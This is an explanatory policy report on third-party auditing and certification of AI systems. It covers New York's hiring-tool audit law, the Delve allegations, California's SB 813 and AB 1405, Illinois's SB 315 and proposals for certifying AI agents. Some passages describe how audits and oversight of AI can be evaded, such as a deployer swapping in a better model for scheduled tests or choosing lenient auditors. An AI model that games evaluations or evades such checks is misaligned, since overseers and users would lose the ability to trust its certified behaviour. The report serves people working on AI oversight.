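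The published results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people bringing it. An employer that suspects its tool is biased therefore has a financial reason to avoid an audit.

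In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its reviews of employers' compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. A summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

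Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Stricter enforcement should catch more employers that plainly fall under the law. But unless the city also changes its definition of a covered tool, an employer can still avoid an audit by giving the tool's score slightly less weight.

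### The allegations against Delve

An audit can also go wrong if the auditor relies on evidence that someone else has prepared. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain security reports, including the SOC 2 reports that the accountants' institute, AICPA, now combines with AIUC-1. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of fabricating evidence for these reports, writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks, and telling clients they complied fully although it had skipped major requirements (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) identifies the writer as a former client.

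Delve's founders deny the allegations. The Tech quotes them calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots. Delve attributed the similarity of its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve also offered every customer a free repeat audit and a penetration test, in which testers try to break into the customer's systems.

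The Tech's April article mentions no finding by a court or regulator. The start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, but that was a business decision, which one founder described as "parting ways". In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called the claims allegations.

The wider concern remains even if the allegations are false. In *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, published in the Journal of Accountancy, Carl Mayes of the AICPA warns that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside platforms and do not apply the professional judgement that AICPA standards require. If a platform both collects the evidence and drafts the conclusions, an auditor who only signs them adds nothing. Similar wording across reports proves little either way, because honest reports on similar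 companies also look alike. A bank that receives a report on a refund agent should ask which cases the auditor chose and tested itself, and request the raw results.

### Choices for certifiers of agents

A certifier could assign auditors at random from a list of firms competent to test a particular kind of agent, so that the developer couldn't choose a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. But a new auditor needs time to learn how a complicated agent works, and changing auditors every year would mean repeating that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A fixed three-year term might be a fair compromise, though it would give the auditor and developer time to become friendly. Random assignment would also achieve little if only two firms knew how to test the agent.

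The certifier could also collect a fee from every applicant and pay auditors from a common pool, so that an auditor's income would not depend on pleasing its client. California's new law on AI auditors also has a rule on how they are paid. Gujarat was able to pay a flat fee because most of its audits involved similar work, but agents vary far more, and a flat fee would encourage auditors to rush the complicated ones. Fees could instead rise with the number of tools and permissions an agent has. A certifier that earns renewal fees only from agents that pass has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor hired by the plant it audits.

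Random re-testing is easier for agents than for factories, because a second tester can examine an exact copy. If a certifier re-tests 20% of reports, an auditor that falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one re-tested. The certifier must still allow for luck. Suppose an agent really fails 3% of the time and two honest testers each run 1,000 independent trials. The standard error of the difference between their results is

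√(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.76 percentage points

They will therefore differ by more than 1.5 points about one time in 20, so the certifier should not punish an auditor for a single gap of that size. The average gap over 25 similar re-tests has a standard error of only about 0.15 points, so an auditor that regularly understated failure rates by half a point would stand out.

If a re-test costs as much as the original test, re-testing 20% of agents adds 20% to the cost of testing. A bonus for matching the re-tests could also encourage auditors to run only the tests they expect the re-testers to use. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A certifier could plant a fault in a copy of the refund agent and reward auditors who find it. The developer would have to help,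 and the faulty copy must never reach customers.

Certifiers should also publish failures. If an agent has a 30% chance of passing any one audit, and the results are independent, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three, so a shop could keep trying and show its bank only the success. A public register of every audit that begins, including those a company abandons, would expose this. It would also give researchers the total they lack in New York, provided the certifier, not the developer, decides which agents need an audit. But companies may avoid a voluntary scheme that publicises their failures, and a detailed account of a weakness could help fraudsters. The certifier could publish the result and the type of failure immediately, and the details once the developer has fixed the fault or a deadline has passed. Legal protection for companies that publish bad results would encourage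 openness, but could make it harder for people the agent had harmed to win compensation.

Auditors might be more careful if people who relied on a false certificate could sue them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that the legal risk from flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. Suing an auditor can also be slow. Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) reports that Deloitte agreed to pay investors $34 million after six years of litigation over its audits for an abandoned nuclear project. In another case, a federal judge rejected a recommendation to dismiss investors' claim that the accounting firm BDO had issued a false clean opinion, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The ruling did not decide whether the claim was true.

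Heavy liability would raise fees and could drive out small firms, and the firms that stayed might hedge their certificates until the certificates meant very little. Auditors should therefore be liable for dishonest or careless work, not for every mistake by a certified agent, since even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% will fail about 100 times in 100,000 conversations. Professional discipline can work alongside lawsuits. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) says that accounting firms in its programme must have other accountants review their practice every three years. That interval would be too long for auditors of agents, since a shop might replace its agent's model many times between reviews.

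Even an honest auditor can report only on what it can examine. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors in New York typically have no direct access to the vendor tool's inner workings or training data. A certifier should therefore require developers and their suppliers to give auditors access to the version in use, its settings and its logs. Some tests should also be unannounced. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of ordinary audits in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. A shop could similarly switch its refund agent to a better model for a scheduled test, so auditors should sometimes pose as customers.

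Developers may object that this access would expose trade secrets and customers' personal data. Auditors could promise confidentiality and read the logs on the shop's own computers, with names removed. But the auditor should choose the cases by number before the shop removes anything, or the shop could leave out the worst ones.

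## The California and Illinois laws on AI auditors

California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will set rules for auditors and formally recognise those with proven expertise, but will not require companies to hire one. California's law began as a plan for private bodies to certify AI products, with certificates that would protect companies from lawsuits.

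### Regulatory markets

The original California plan resembled a regulatory market, in which a government decides what results it wants and private bodies compete to make companies achieve them. Hadfield and Clark propose such markets for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which develops an idea from their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University and Clark is at the AI developer Anthropic. They argue that officials lack the technical skill to turn a law into detailed requirements for AI and keep those requirements current. They also argue that if officials leave the details to industry standards bodies, private companies end up deciding questions that voters should control, such as what counts as unfair treatment.

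In their model, the government sets outcomes. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, work out how to achieve the outcomes and apply for a licence. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and can switch. The regulator might write rules, inspect a company's data, use its own AI to look for dangerous behaviour, or collect fines. The government checks whether regulators achieve the outcomes and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that does not.

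The most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of an advanced model had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A panel of experts would license only companies whose work gave high confidence that terrorists could not use the model to make such weapons. The panel would rely on its judgement at first and add specific measurements as knowledge improved.

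Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to draw engineers and investors into checking AI, which governments have struggled to do. Officials would also supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, and a company that hired it could sell in all of them. Each country would judge the private regulators for itself, whereas under the UN rules for driverless cars, countries accept one another's approvals.

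The main danger is that verifiers will compete to be lenient, because companies will prefer whichever gives them the least trouble. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, since any that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. That threat works only if the government carries it out often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier makes $1 million a year and could make $200,000 more by being lenient. If losing its licence would cost it five years of ordinary profit, or $5 million, leniency is profitable unless it brings more than a 4% chance each year of losing the licence. If officials revoke the licence in only one in ten of the cases they detect, a lenient verifier's chance of being detected each year has to be above 40%.

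Hadfield and Clark give two examples of governments that failed at this kind of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was badly underfunded. They accept that their model cannot make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory model of regulatory markets, also treats the incentives a government gives private regulators as central to whether AI becomes safer.

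Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among private regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Few companies build the most advanced models, so the market in their own example, which concerns biological weapons, may be one of the harder ones to create. Private regulation would work better for agents that handle refunds or bookings, since many businesses use them and their results are easier to measure.

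### How certified developers lost their legal protection

In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 proposed a voluntary version of this market. California's attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. Each body would propose how long its certificates lasted and which updates required a new one, and it would have to decertify any product that no longer met its requirements. The certified applications could have included AI agents, so this version came much closer to certifying agents than the law California eventually passed.

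The reward for getting certified was legal protection. People in California are generally liable for injuries they cause through carelessness, but under the March version, a defendant could avoid claims for personal injury or property damage if the product was certified at the time, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable. The analysis adds that businesses would have a reason not to examine certified products for danger, because evidence of what they knew could help show intent.

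The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such claims, argued that courts can already take a company's compliance with good safety standards into account. They said injured people should not lose their rights because a certifier's standards were poor. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) and two allied groups added that developers under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners and still be protected. The committee's staff also feared that certifiers would compete by lowering their standards, and doubted that the attorney general could monitor them.

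The argument for the protection was that a voluntary scheme needs to offer some reward. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill for encouraging cooperation without heavy-handed regulation, but warned legislators against creating expectations too early about who certifies that companies act in good faith. The committee's staff replied that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

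McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care. A court would accept this unless it found evidence to the contrary. For example, if a certified delivery robot injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian's lawyer could try to rebut the presumption with emails showing that the developer ignored warnings about the brakes. The presumption covered only developers, not the businesses that used their products.

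| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit | What the emails can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Help only if they prove intent |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Overcome the presumption |
| September 2026 | Relevant to the case but not conclusive | Count as evidence alongside the audit |

An injured person usually has to prove carelessness anyway, so the May presumption would have protected developers much less than the original defence. The presumption would probably have most affected people who suspected carelessness but could not get the developer's internal records.

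By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption. The successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it was removed in the same revision that moved the attorney general's role to a new commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), written for the Senate's vote that month, gives no reason for the change. The objections about liability are the most likely reason, since they had already forced one concession. Cost may have contributed, because fiscal staff had warned that the presumption could make court cases more complex. By July, neither the consumer lawyers nor CITED was listed as an opponent, but by then the bill had also dropped private bodies' power to certify products, which CITED had opposed too.

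### The law signed in September 2026

The bill changed twice more. The June 2026 version assigned a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the July amendment that made an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. Legislators then dropped the commission and both levels of standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September.

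Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. By 1 January 2028, it must publish its application requirements, criteria, and procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses.

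An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report. The rule doesn't stop a company from giving next year's work to a more lenient IVO, which was the plants' main source of influence over their auditors in Gujarat.

The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must take account of:

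- failure to follow appropriate standards
- serious misstatements in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest
- poor record-keeping
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Most of these concern how the IVO behaves. The 2025 bill would also have let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified product caused significant harm, or if new technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete. Under the final law, the agency could treat repeated failures to spot serious faults as evidence of incompetence. But it has no duty to measure what happens to the systems an IVO has assessed, and Hadfield and Clark's defence against lax verifiers depends on that measurement.

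Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and disclose changes to its application, its governance policies or any funding that bears on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must explain the redactions and keep the original for five years. The law does not require the IVO to report how many systems it assessed or how many had serious faults, so legislators might not be able to tell from the reports which IVO was the most lenient.

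Nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office. Companies could already pay for independent testing, as CIO Dive notes, so the law mainly adds official recognition of certain testers. The state must announce that it does not endorse any AI system.

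The clause on lawsuits applies only to claims that an AI system caused harm. It makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed" under a standard identified under the law, but doesn't mention the audit's result. A developer could use the audit to show that it took care, but an injured person could point to a fault that the auditor found and the developer didn't fix. It's uncertain which standards will count. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, but the final law no longer requires anyone to write standards for AI systems themselves.

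### A register of AI auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law.

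An earlier version of the definition covered only audits that a state law required, and as of July 2026 California had not enacted any such requirement for AI. The final definition is broader and could include voluntary audits, but it still centres on controls. An audit of whether a company records and investigates complaints about its screening agent, as a state law might require, is probably covered, but a test that only measures how often the agent overlooks good applicants may not be.

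Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor provides its contact details, any certifications, the California laws under which it works, and a description of its procedures, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it. Auditors must assign people who together have the necessary skills, and must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", though few such standards exist yet for many kinds of agent.

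The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor may not have an interest in its client that would impair its judgement, apart from reasonable pay. It also may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client. That rule could create problems for AIUC if it ran covered audits, because it advises the clients it tests. Nobody may work on an audit if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility for its subject as an employee of the client. An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but can do so once it ends. The 2025 bill would have made them wait 12 months.

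The auditor's report must give the scope and results of the audit, suggest how to fix each deficiency where appropriate, and state whether the client followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Without this last requirement, an audit could look thorough even if the client had withheld half the records. The report goes to the client, but the law doesn't require the auditor or the client to publish it.

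Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. After giving an auditor a chance to correct or contest a problem, the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates them.

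The register could be expensive. The agency estimated that the earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may cover no more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors split a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small company or university laboratory with better technical skills might not register.

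### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products run. MLex (2026) describes it as the first American state law to require third-party audits of such companies. Avoiding this revenue threshold would be much harder for a developer than avoiding a bias audit is for New York employers.

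Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft or attack, and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must update the framework every year. According to the Assembly committee's account of the bill the Illinois legislature passed, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. That assessment covers whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the authority they need.

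The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for this work. That is much better access than auditors in New York usually have, though a developer and its auditor may disagree about what is necessary. The report must list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can see the report, but the public gets only a high-level summary on the developer's website.

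This kind of audit can establish whether a developer did what it promised. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. The auditor can ask for the test results and the release date, and report a violation if the test was run after the release. But if the developer promises only a weak test, it can run that test on time and pass the audit. Developers have to publish their frameworks, and public criticism of them is the main check on weak promises.

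The developer also hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system. A report that discloses conflicts of interest will help officials spot the worst cases, but the law's published outline doesn't include random assignment or repeat audits.

### Virginia and Congress

Other states are moving more slowly. MLex reports that Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes to evaluate auditing and independent verification. Virginia's law to study the subject is a much smaller commitment than Illinois's requirement. A study could still be useful if it tried several ways of choosing auditors for the same developer or product, since California's law will produce little evidence about which works best.

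A federal proposal came closest to Hadfield and Clark's model. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted records and staff. The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer complied, so it could criticise a weak framework even if the developer had followed it.

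| | Who has the main duty | What the auditor examines | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | IVOs that seek designation; no company has to hire one | The risks of an AI system or model | The law does not say |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors, who must register from 2029 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | State officials; the public gets a summary |
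| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Compliance, and whether safeguards are adequate | The federal Center; the public gets combined findings |

The discussion draft had no legal force. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also require audits of frontier developers. It would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or transparency about frontier risks. Illinois's yearly audit looks like such an obligation. California's two laws seem less likely to be overridden, since one is voluntary for developers and the other places its duties on auditors, but the Act could block a later California law that made audits compulsory. The Act had not advanced by 10 September, according to MLex.

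### Arguments for and against private verification

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argues that expert private bodies can adapt to new technology faster than fixed regulations can. It compares IVOs to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, and to the LEED scheme for green buildings. The Board's example supports having experts write standards, but the Board does not audit companies' accounts or compete for their business, so its example is little help in predicting how honest a paid verifier will be. Fathom also has an interest in the outcome, because in 2025 it hoped to become a certifier. It estimated that year that only a handful of organisations were qualified. If that is still true, companies will have little choice of IVO, and the agency may be reluctant to suspend one.

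The California Chamber of Commerce also criticized the scheme, arguing in 2025 that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and that the attorney general lacked the technical expertise. In 2026 it added that seven commissioners could not understand AI in fields as different as healthcare and transport. Legislators addressed much of this criticism by removing the commission and requiring working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers will know a lot about how AI systems fail, but they will also advise on who is fit to inspect their employers.

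The Chamber and other business groups also say that AI auditing is too immature for a register because it lacks agreed procedures, professional rules and enough trained people. This is a strong argument against making every company buy an audit immediately, but a weaker one against AB 1405, which allows more than two years to prepare and supplies some of the missing professional rules. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replies in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that people will move into auditing once there is demand for it. Demand will bring in more people, but it won't ensure that they are competent. TechNet, a technology trade group, warns that developers may face conflicting rules in different states. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards, and to accept equivalent audits where practicable.

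Anthropic wants stronger rules than California adopted. In 2024 it called for third-party testing that industry, government and academics would develop gradually. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under the company's accompanying proposal, evaluators would get unredacted risk reports and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish their own assessment, including any disagreement with the developer.

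Anthropic would itself have to undergo these tests, which makes its support more credible, although large companies can also afford compulsory audits more easily than new competitors. Anthropic suggests funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund so that they wouldn't depend on any one developer, a weakness that California didn't address. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California laws but would prefer a national standard.

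Civil-society groups disagree about private verification itself. In 2025, CITED and its allies objected to handing regulatory authority to private bodies and said it would be best to regulate AI like other products that can cause substantial harm. Hadfield and Clark would reply that government lacks the skill to do this alone. The final version of SB 813 mostly avoids this dispute, because IVOs have no power to make rules for companies or block product releases. TechEquity, a member of that alliance, opposed SB 813 but supported AB 1405. It said independent audits might have caught errors earlier in automated systems that affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance. This suggests that it objected to legal protection and private rule-making, not to audits.

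### No certificate for an agent

MLex reports that incidents involving AI agents increased concern about whether companies can evaluate their own systems. Neither state's laws create a certificate for an agent. California's designation of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is close to accreditation, and the state's AB 1405 governs how auditors behave and report. Illinois's audits examine a company's compliance and internal controls.

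Suppose the online shop with the refund agent starts selling in California. Once the agency has designated some IVOs, the shop could hire one to assess the agent, and its bank might reasonably trust the result more than a report from an unknown tester. But the shop would not receive an official certificate with a list of permitted tools, an expiry date or a rule for model changes. If the shop gave the agent a web browser the next day, SB 813 would not require it to tell the IVO, and the IVO would have no certificate to revoke.

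Illinois's law would not apply to the shop. If the developer of the underlying model is large enough, the shop could read the public summary of the developer's audit to learn whether the developer follows its own procedures for catastrophic risks. The summary would not cover how often the refund agent pays a fraudster.

AB 1405's rules on reports may be the most useful part of these laws for the bank. If the shop has a covered audit after 2028, the bank can ask to see the list of what the auditor could not examine and check whether the payment tool is on it. The shop doesn't have to show the report, but the bank can refuse to connect the agent without seeing it.
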